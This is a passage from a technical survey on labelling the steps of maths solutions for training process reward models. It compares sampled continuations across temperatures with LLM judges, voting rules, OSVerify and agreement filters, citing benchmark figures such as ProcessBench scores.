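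They explain this partly by noting that splitting the samples between temperatures leaves fewer useful ones for each prefix. Suppose two hard prefixes have different best temperatures, each with a success rate of 0.06, and neither prefix ever succeeds at the other's best temperature. If 32 samples are split evenly between the two temperatures, only 16 are useful for each prefix, and each prefix passes 63% of the time. If all 32 are drawn at a single temperature between the two, where both prefixes have a success rate of 0.04, each passes 73% of the time. With an intermediate success rate of only 0.02, each would pass 48% of the time, and splitting would be better. In general, splitting is better only if the intermediate success rate is less than about half the best one. Orly and colleagues found that problems of similar hardness usually share a temperature at which most of them have a success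 rate above that threshold.

Mixing temperatures has further drawbacks for labelling steps. It gives continuations from a wrong step several temperatures at which they might repair the error or guess the right answer. It also makes the soft score an average of the success rates at different temperatures, so the score depends on the mixture.

Continuations can also be varied by changing their first token. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) compares this method with sampling at temperatures of 1.3 and 1.6. Varying the first token gave higher pass@k for two small models, with the clearest advantage between k = 8 and k = 32. In the three-token example, a continuation that has to start with C succeeds 99.9% of the time at T = 0.5, because the low temperature makes mistakes in the later tokens rare. The method could lead the rule to accept correct steps it would otherwise reject, but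 it would also push the completer onto unusual routes after a wrong step.

### Tests on partial solutions

No experiment described here measures how false rejections and false acceptances change with the completer's temperature, though a few come close. In MiPS, Wang and colleagues set the temperature for writing solutions separately from the temperature for continuing them, which is sensible because the first affects which mistakes the dataset contains and the second affects how often the rule detects them.

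*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) sampled five completions after each step of 300 solutions, at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0, to measure whether the model's uncertainty fell at every step. Solutions where it did were correct more often, by 23.1 percentage points at T = 0.3 and 21.9 points at T = 0.7, so the signal is not very sensitive to temperature between these values. This may not hold for any-of-k labels, because the signal measures the spread of the answers, while a single rare success can change an any-of-k label.

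*AlphaMath Almost Zero* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) sampled several candidates for the next step of a partial solution and used a trained model's value predictions to select which to keep. Low temperatures limited the results because the candidates were too similar, and results improved at higher temperatures. The selection relied on predicted value, however, so the experiment shows only that varied continuations can contain better steps.

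Other researchers have continued faulty solutions at a single temperature, and repeating their experiments at several would show how recovery changes. For example, *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) took one wrong solution to each of 131 MATH problems, cut it at nine points from 10% to 90% of its length, and sampled 32 continuations from each cut. Estimating q(T) this way would first require marking where the error occurs in each solution, because the first 10% of a wrong solution may still be correct.

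### Incoherent text and missing answers

At high temperatures, completers make more mistakes and eventually write nonsense. *Step-Controlled DPO* (2024) tested a version of Mistral-7B on GSM8K and MATH at temperatures up to 1.7. Accuracy was fairly stable up to 1.0 and then declined. Its method raises the temperature to produce faulty steps for training.

The decline also depends on how the sampler treats unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling, a widely used method, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities reach a set total, often 0.95, and drops the rest. In the three-token example, A and B together have a probability of 98.4% at T = 0.5, so a top-p of 0.95 removes C. If only C leads to a solution, p is then exactly zero, and taking more samples won't help. At T = 1, A and B reach only 91.0%, so C stays. This holds if the sampler applies the temperature before top-p, which is the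 usual order.

A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so top-p lets in more of the tokens that cause errors. Top-nσ sampling avoids this by keeping only tokens whose scores lie within n standard deviations of the highest score. Dividing every score by T divides both the gaps between scores and their standard deviation by T, so the same tokens remain at every temperature. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) compared the two methods on recent competition problems with six models. At T = 1.3, top-nσ got 40.2% right, about the same as its 39.6% at T = 1, while top-p at 0.95 got 27.4%. The effect of a temperature setting therefore depends heavily on the top-p or similar setting used with it.

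The answer checker also counts a continuation as a failure if it never gives a parseable answer. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that this happened less often at a higher temperature for Gemini 3 Flash, which had to put the shuffled steps of 6,885 everyday procedures from wikiHow back in order. At T = 0, 440 of its answers were unparseable, compared with 57 at T = 1.

The share of exactly right orders was nearly the same at T = 0 (58.7%) and T = 1 (59.4%). If those figures count unparseable answers as wrong, about 63% of the readable answers were right at T = 0 and about 60% at T = 1. So T = 1 probably did slightly better overall because more of its answers were readable. The task doesn't involve continuing a mathematical solution, but the result shows that lowering the temperature does not reliably produce well-formed answers.

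Rahmani and colleagues do not explain the difference. The model may be getting stuck in loops. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes how reasoning models at low temperatures can restart after a contradiction and return to the same mistaken path. Higher temperatures reduce looping but do not fix the model's learned errors. A looping continuation can reach its length limit without an answer, and at T = 0 every repeat would do the same.

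Some commercial reasoning models do not let users set the temperature. With such a completer, users can still choose k, the acceptance threshold, the length limit and the wording of the prompt. It is still worth checking that repeated continuations from the same prefix differ.

### A pilot sweep

No published results give the best temperature for labelling steps, so the practical solution is to measure both error rates on a small set before labelling a large one.

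1. Label about 200 correct steps and 200 wrong ones by hand. Use solutions like those in the full dataset, and take each wrong step from the first error in a solution. A random sample would contain too few wrong steps. With 200 of them, a measured false acceptance rate of 30% has a margin of error of about six points.

2. Fix the completer, prompt, top-p, length limit and answer checker, since each of them affects the success rates.

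3. Draw 64 continuations from every prefix at each of five temperatures, such as 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. This takes 128,000 continuations, a small fraction of the millions needed to label a large dataset.

4. Record whether each continuation reached the reference answer, reached another answer or gave no readable answer. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also records whether a continuation repeats the original wrong answer, which shows how often the completer simply follows the mistake. If most failures at some temperature have no readable answer, a longer limit or better extraction may help more than a new temperature.

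5. For each temperature, calculate both error rates for every k up to 64 with the pass@k formula, as when choosing k alone.

6. Plot false rejections on the horizontal axis and false acceptances on the vertical axis, with one curve per temperature and one point per k. If one curve lies below the others throughout, its temperature gives the best labels. If two curves nearly coincide, the temperature that reaches the same point with a smaller k is cheaper. If they cross, the choice depends on how common wrong steps are in the full dataset and on which error does more harm.

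7. Choose the temperature and k using half of the labelled steps, then measure the error rates on the other half. The sweep compares 320 combinations, so the best result on the first half will be partly luck.

The pilot steps do not need to match the difficulty of the full dataset exactly. Orly and colleagues chose temperatures on problem sets with a heavily distorted mix of difficulty, and in about 90% of cases performance on the original mix was still within 10% of the best. That result covers only the chance of finding a right answer, so it supports the estimate of false rejections. For false acceptances, the pilot should contain the same kinds of mistakes as the full dataset, because a completer may easily repair an arithmetic slip at a temperature where it still follows a false assumption.

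## Direct judging, and combining the two methods

A direct judge is a language model that reads a solution and states whether a step is correct, without continuing to a final answer. It needs no reference answer, so it also works on proofs and unsolved problems, and it can name the fault it finds. Zhang and colleagues, of the Qwen team, prompt the model to go through a solution in order and verify or recalculate each paragraph. At the first error, the model has to describe the error and its cause, suggest a correction, and stop. One response therefore labels a whole solution, with no need to sample continuations from every step.

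A good judge also avoids some of the mistakes that continuations cause in the polynomial problem. It can reject the step "r = 4" because nothing in the problem supports it, even if every continuation from that step ends in 24. It can accept the multiplied-out brackets after checking the coefficients, even if the solution is hard to finish from there.

But a judge can overlook an error or object to a sound step, and models differ in which mistake they make more often. The table shows results for three judges from 2024 on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench.

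| Judge | First error found in faulty solutions | Error-free solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 38.7% | 92.6% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.4% | 54.6% |
| o1-mini | 80.2% | 95.6% |

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct misses most errors. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, finds more of them but also reports errors in almost half of the error-free solutions. OpenAI's o1-mini does better on both counts, so a judge can find more errors without raising more false alarms.

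### The same solutions, labelled in two ways

Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods by labelling the same 860,000 solutions twice, once by sampling continuations and once with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on each set of labels, and another on 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K. They tested how well each model found the first error in ProcessBench solutions and how often it picked a correct answer from eight candidates.

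| Source of the labels | Finding the first error (average F1) | Choosing among 8 solutions (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Direct judge | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Humans | 56.5 | 64.9 |

These scores are for models trained on the labels, so they do not measure what share of the labels was correct. A model can average out random mistakes in its training data, and it can also fail to learn from good labels. The judge scores 61.2 on ProcessBench when prompted directly, while the smaller model trained on its labels scores 46.5.

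Only the comparison between continuations and the judge is controlled, because the human labels cover different solutions, all to MATH problems. There are also fewer human labels, which makes their lead in finding errors more impressive, but the lead could partly reflect which solutions people labelled.

The model trained on continuation labels did better than the model trained on the judge's labels on easy problems and much worse on hard ones. On GSM8K, it found the first error in 62.3% of faulty solutions, compared with 44.0% for the other model. On OlympiadBench, it found the first error in 12.7% of faulty solutions, compared with 24.7%, and accepted 41.3% of error-free solutions, compared with 97.1%.

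Frequent false rejections on hard problems would produce this pattern, because a model trained on those labels learns to reject sound reasoning. But continuation labels do not always make a model this strict. A model trained on the Math-Shepherd labels accepted 93.8% of the same error-free solutions and found only 7.4% of the errors.

### Why the ranking reverses

Continuation labels came last at finding errors but first at choosing solutions because a chosen solution is scored only on its final answer. Suppose one candidate reaches the right answer through a faulty step, and another gets the wrong answer because of a mistake near the end. A model that is good at finding errors gives both a low score and may pick either. A model that predicts success will probably pick the first, which the test counts as the better choice.

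ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a right answer but a faulty step. Averaged over the four problem sets, the model trained on Math-Shepherd labels located the error in 3.8% of these solutions, and the model trained on human labels located it in 38.2%. Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking of continuation, judge and human labels on these solutions was the reverse of their ranking in the best-of-8 test.

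Some process reward models also behave much like graders of the final answer. For four of the public models that Zhang and colleagues examined, more than 40% of solutions had their lowest step score on the last step, which usually contains the answer.

The reversal is small, however. Continuation labels beat human labels by one percentage point on average over seven benchmarks, and about two-thirds of that comes from a single benchmark, Minerva Math. Taking the most common answer among the eight candidates, with no reward model, was right 66.2% of the time, more often than any of the three models. The differences in finding errors are much larger and are better evidence about the labels.

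### Voting over verdicts

A judge can give different verdicts on the same step, so one can sample several and combine them. Applying the any-of-k rule to verdicts means accepting a step if at least one of k judgments approves it. If a single judgment approves a correct step with probability a and a wrong step with probability b, the error formulas for continuations apply with a and b in place of p and q. Two other rules are to accept a step if most judgments approve it, or only if all do. The next table compares the three rules for five judgments and four invented kinds of step.

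| Kind of step | Error | One judgment | Any of 5 approves | Majority approves | All 5 approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and familiar (a = 0.9) | Rejected | 10% | 0.001% | 0.9% | 41% |
| Correct but unusual (a = 0.4) | Rejected | 60% | 7.8% | 68% | 99% |
| Wrong in an obvious way (b = 0.3) | Accepted | 30% | 83% | 16% | 0.2% |
| Wrong in a subtle way (b = 0.7) | Accepted | 70% | 99.8% | 84% | 17% |

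Majority voting lowers the error rate for the familiar correct step and the obvious mistake, because a single verdict on either is usually right. It raises the error rate for the unusual correct step and the subtle mistake, where a single verdict is usually wrong. More votes would push all four error rates further in the same direction, towards 0% or 100%. The any-of-5 rule accepts most unusual correct steps but also nearly all subtle mistakes, while requiring unanimous approval rejects most of both.

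One approval is also a weaker reason to accept a step than one sound continuation, because the continuation shows that the prefix allows a solution, while the approval is only the judge's opinion. A judge that rejects a step can name a specific fault that someone else can check, so if either verdict deserves extra weight, it is usually the rejection.

Recent data on repeated verdicts fit this calculation. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested judges on whether research reports and the logs of coding agents met written requirements. For six models, they compared single verdicts with majority votes over repeated verdicts from the same model. Voting improved the results, but most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. They conclude that further votes cannot correct errors that a judge makes consistently. Their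 task is not mathematics, and they report only the overall effect, which can easily hide cases where voting made a judge's usual mistake more likely.

Peng and colleagues found two main faults in the judges' incorrect verdicts. Judges accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole requirement, and they added requirements of their own. In mathematics, the first fault would cause false acceptances and the second false rejections. The wording of the prompt can shift the balance between them. On the coding logs, a prompt requiring explicit and complete evidence raised one model's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points and lowered another's by 9.2.

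Votes from different models may correct more errors than repeated votes from one. Three of the strongest judges that Peng and colleagues tested made quite different errors, which overlapped by an average of 16.1% on the research reports and 20.6% on the coding logs. Judges' errors do not differ this much on every task, since many wrong answers in Iyengar's experiment were accepted by most of the judges.

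### Putting a limit on false rejections

Instead of fixing a voting rule in advance, one can decide how many false rejections are tolerable and then reject as many wrong solutions as possible within that limit. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, call this one-sided verification. They have research problems in mind, where valid solutions are rare and experts must read every solution that the judge lets through. If v is the share of solutions that are valid, F the false rejection rate and R the share of invalid solutions rejected, the number that experts read for each valid one they find is

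1 + (1 − v)(1 − R) / (v(1 − F))

With v = 0.1 and F = 0.05, raising R from 38.4% to 70.4% lowers this number from 6.8 to 3.8.

Nie and colleagues sampled 16 verdicts on each whole solution and compared several rules for combining them. Pessimistic voting rejects a solution if any verdict rejects it. Optimistic voting rejects it only if all 16 do, which is the any-of-k rule applied to verdicts. A third rule requires whatever number of rejecting verdicts works best while rejecting at most 5% of valid solutions. The table gives the share of invalid solutions rejected under the same 5% limit. The problems come from the Putnam competition for university students and from Hard2Verify.

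| Rule | Putnam, gpt-oss-120b | Hard2Verify, gpt-oss-120b | Putnam, GPT-5 mini | Hard2Verify, GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0% | 1.8% | 0% | 82.9% |
| Optimistic | 19.7% | 33.3% | 34.6% | 50.9% |
| Best number of votes | 38.4% | 69.2% | 58.1% | 82.9% |
| OSVerify (explained below) | 70.4% | 84.7% | 82.9% | 85.7% |

A zero means the rule rejected too many valid solutions, so Nie and colleagues accepted every solution instead. Pessimistic voting usually failed this way, because one mistaken objection in 16 is enough to reject a valid solution. It did well only when GPT-5 mini judged Hard2Verify solutions. Optimistic voting stayed within the 5% limit but accepted most invalid Putnam solutions.

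Even optimistic voting failed on the Putnam problems with gpt-oss-120b when Nie and colleagues allowed no false rejections, so at least one of the 50 valid solutions must have been rejected in all 16 votes. Under the 5% limit, increasing the number of votes from 16 to 64 slightly lowered the share of invalid Putnam solutions that the best voting threshold rejected, from 41.4% to 39.7%.

Nie and colleagues' own method, OSVerify, separates finding a possible error from confirming it. It uses one prompt to look for errors in the whole solution and then in smaller and smaller parts of it. It uses a second prompt, containing the full solution and one proposed error, to classify that error as false, minor or substantial. OSVerify repeats this check 16 times for each proposed error and rejects the solution if any error gets enough "substantial" votes, so a single mistaken objection is no longer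 enough to reject a solution.

The method works because checking a named error is easier than searching for one. On research-level problems, gpt-oss-120b gave an invalid solution a higher rejection score than a valid one 68% of the time. It ranked pairs correctly 90% of the time when it had to tell substantial errors from false or minor ones. Training the model used for the second prompt by reinforcement learning raised the share of invalid Putnam solutions rejected from 0% to 85.8%, with no false rejections allowed.

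For their main results, Nie and colleagues chose the voting threshold using the same solutions they tested on, which unfairly favours any rule with an adjustable threshold. In a fairer test, they set the threshold using 100 other valid solutions, again aiming for at most 5% false rejections. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 invalid Putnam solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones. Ordinary voting could not reject anything under the same procedure, because too many of the 100 valid solutions had received 16 rejections.

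OSVerify uses a lot of compute. On Hard2Verify, it used about 187,000 tokens per solution, roughly half of them to check the proposed errors. But when OSVerify and voting each used about 128,000 tokens per Putnam solution under the 5% limit, OSVerify rejected 86.2% of the invalid solutions and voting rejected 41.4%.

The experiments involve judging whole solutions, but the same approach suits labelling individual steps. A labeller could ignore a judge's objection to a step until a check with a separate prompt has confirmed the fault, and could use steps that people have already marked correct to choose how many confirmations to require.

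### Keeping only the solutions on which both methods agree

Continuations and judges make different mistakes, so their agreement is better evidence than either label alone. Zhang and colleagues keep a solution only if both methods place the first error at the same step, or both find no error. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A model trained on those solutions found errors about as well as one trained on all 860,000 with the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all 860,000 with the continuation labels.

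The filter removes several kinds of solution:

- On a hard problem, the completer fails from a correct step, but the judge finds no error. The filter removes a false rejection.
- The completer repairs a mistake that the judge notices. The filter removes a false acceptance.
- The judge overlooks a mistake that makes every continuation fail. The continuation label was right, and the filter discards it anyway.
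- The judge objects to a sound step that the completer can finish from. Again, the filter discards a good continuation label.

The filter keeps a bad label when both methods make the same mistake. If a step contains a subtle error, the judge may overlook it and a strong completer may repair it without comment, so both labels are positive. The filter also probably makes the training data easier, since hard problems are where the completer fails most often and the judge overlooks more errors.

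Zhang and colleagues used the same filter on the training data for their released process reward models. The version with 7 billion parameters scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, while the much larger judge used in the filter scored 61.2. The judge alone could not account for the smaller model's performance, so the continuations evidently contributed useful information, although the smaller model also started from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics.

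The released model also picked a right answer from eight candidates 67.6% of the time, more often than majority voting or any model in the earlier comparison, so a model can become good at finding errors without getting worse at choosing solutions. Choosing solutions well is still poor evidence that a model can find errors. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen reward model that scores whole solutions picked a right answer 68.9% of the time but scored only 38.9 on ProcessBench.

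### Keeping only the steps on which two completers agree

In the Athena project, Wang and colleagues keep a step only if a weak and a strong completer give it the same any-of-8 label. In their test on 50 problems, this raised label accuracy to 94.1%, from 78.2% for the weak completer alone and 83.4% for the strong one.

These three figures also determine how many steps the filter discards, provided they all refer to the same steps. Let s be the share of steps on which the completers agree. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, because a label can only be 0 or 1. Adding their accuracies therefore counts every correct agreement twice and every disagreement once:

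0.782 + 0.834 = 2 · 0.941s + (1 − s)

This gives s = 0.70, so the filter discards about 30% of the steps, and the strong completer was right on roughly six in ten of those. If the two completers' mistakes had been independent, 94.7% of their shared labels would have been right, so they seem to have had few mistakes in common on this small sample.

The filter mainly discards correct steps that only the strong completer can finish from and wrong steps that only the strong completer can repair. With the invented success rates from the earlier comparison of a weak and a strong completer, it keeps 57% of the correct steps but only 13% of the wrong ones. About 97% of the remaining labels are right, but wrong steps fall from 20% of the data to 5%, and more than half of the remaining wrong steps are labelled correct.

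Even with highly accurate labels, a dataset can therefore have too few examples of errors. Wang and colleagues partly made up for this by repeating solutions that contain a negative label, but repetition cannot restore the kinds of error that the filter removed.

A model trained on 5,000 filtered solutions chose right answers almost as often as one trained on 300,000 ordinary ones, scoring 75.2% against 75.5% on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics problems with images. Producing the filtered set took about one forty-fifth of the computing time needed for the ordinary set. Most of this saving does not come from the filter. With the same training method, a model scored 73.6% when trained on 5,000 randomly chosen solutions and 74.8% when trained on 5,000 filtered ones, a gain of only about one point.

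The two filters catch different errors. Both of Athena's completers will accept "r = 4" in the polynomial problem, so requiring them to agree does not filter it out, but a judge may reject it. Fluent text can mislead a judge, whereas the completers still have to reach an answer that a program can check.

### Training a judge on continuation labels

In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) combine the methods differently, using continuations to train a judge. They sample 16 continuations from each step and use the results to label the step. The judge reads the problem, the earlier steps and the new step, writes an analysis, and gives a verdict. It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise, and reinforcement learning makes successful ways of judging more likely. The trained judge doesn't need continuations or a reference answer.

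Xiong and colleagues tried the any-of-16 rule and two labels that also depend on whether the step raised or lowered the success rate. The first is a ratio like EpicPRM's, but it divides by the success rate just before the step instead of the rate from the problem alone. One threshold they used for it was 0.8. The second, the effective reward, is Setlur and colleagues' score, which combines a step's success rate with the improvement it brings. Xiong and colleagues measure that improvement by the change in the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds.

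The table gives average ProcessBench scores for models with 7 billion parameters. The classifier learned from the same labels but outputs a verdict without any analysis.

| Label | Classifier | Trained judge | Trained judge, majority of 8 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 16 | 38.9 | 53.8 | 55.8 |
| Ratio of success rates | 35.7 | 60.5 | 61.8 |
| Effective reward | 39.7 | 61.9 | 64.1 |

With the any-of-16 labels, the judge scored 15 points higher than the classifier, although both were trained on the same flawed labels. This is probably because a classifier can learn anything that predicts the label, including signs that the completer will fail later, while a judge that has to write an analysis first is more likely to match the label by checking the mathematics. The better labels raised the judge's score by up to 8 points but made little difference to the classifier's.

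Both the written analysis and the reinforcement learning improved scores. With the ratio labels, a model trained by reinforcement learning to give only a verdict scored 47.9, compared with 60.5 for the full method. The analysis made much less difference for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, probably because that model could not reason well enough to benefit. Replacing reinforcement learning with training on a fixed set of successful judgments lowered the smaller model's score from 36.2 to 23.1.

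Xiong and colleagues also had to balance the training data so that half the steps had a positive label. Without this, the judge tended to approve everything, and its score fell to 47.9. Majority voting over eight verdicts added only 1.3 to 2.2 points. They attribute this small gain to the fact that only two verdicts are possible.

The judge can also guide a model while it solves a problem. The solver writes one step at a time and replaces any step the judge rejects, with up to five attempts. This raised the 7-billion-parameter solver's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 73.3% to 79.0% with the ratio labels, and to 76.7% with the classifier.

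StepWiser scores 61.9, about the same as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model ten times its size. This is below the filtered Qwen model's 73.5 and far below o1-mini's 87.9. Generating StepWiser's labels for 40,000 problems took about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs.

### How well judges find errors in 2026

The strongest judges now find errors in research mathematics that experts and other AI systems have missed. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify with leading commercial models on 11 OpenAI preprints that each solve a central problem in their field. OSVerify found mistakes in all 11, and experts confirmed them. The main conclusions held after revision. In a paper on the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory, OSVerify found an error that the human authors had missed and that other AI systems had not caught in 12 rounds of review.

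These cases show that a judge can find difficult errors, but benchmarks give a better idea of how many it misses. Nie and colleagues combined OSVerify with a method that splits a proof into self-contained blocks, using the older open model gpt-oss-120b for both. The combination rejected 94.4% of the invalid Hard2Verify solutions while staying within the limit of 5% false rejections. The test had only 37 valid solutions, so that limit allowed at most one false rejection, and the true false rejection rate could be considerably higher.

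Human labels on such problems also contain errors. Nie and colleagues checked Hard2Verify and found that 5 of the 42 solutions that experts had marked as entirely correct were invalid. A judge that correctly rejected these solutions would have been scored as wrong. One of the five relied on a false claim about how a rectangle can be divided into smaller rectangles.

Grading partial credit seems to be harder than detecting an invalid proof. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into correct solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts and 20 language models graded the 48 resulting proofs from 0 to 7. The experts agreed with each other more closely than any model agreed with the experts. The two experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Because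 a grade depends on how serious an error is, a model can find the faulty step and still assign the wrong grade.

A judge's approval of every step does not guarantee sound reasoning either. Gupta and colleagues tested a system that rewrites a solution as a series of small steps and certifies it only if language-model judges accept all of them. Using its strongest configuration of open models, the system certified 105 answers to graduate-level science questions, and 92 (87.6%) were right. Separate language-model auditors, which did not see the reference answers, accepted only 61.0% to 67.6% of the certified arguments, depending on how their verdicts were combined. In 25 cases, the answer was right but the main auditor rejected the argument.

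No human checked these arguments, so the auditors may have been too strict. The auditors also saw a shortened version that could have left out necessary context. The results depended heavily on the choice of auditor. Open models accepted about 89% to 94% of the same arguments, and pairs of them agreed on which to reject barely more often than chance.

The extra checking did not clearly improve the choice of answers. Gupta and colleagues also had the solver answer each question eight times, which produced about as much text as the certification system, and kept an answer only when enough of the attempts agreed. At the same coverage of 35%, this simple vote was right 82.9% of the time. The 4.8 percentage point difference between the two methods could be due to chance.
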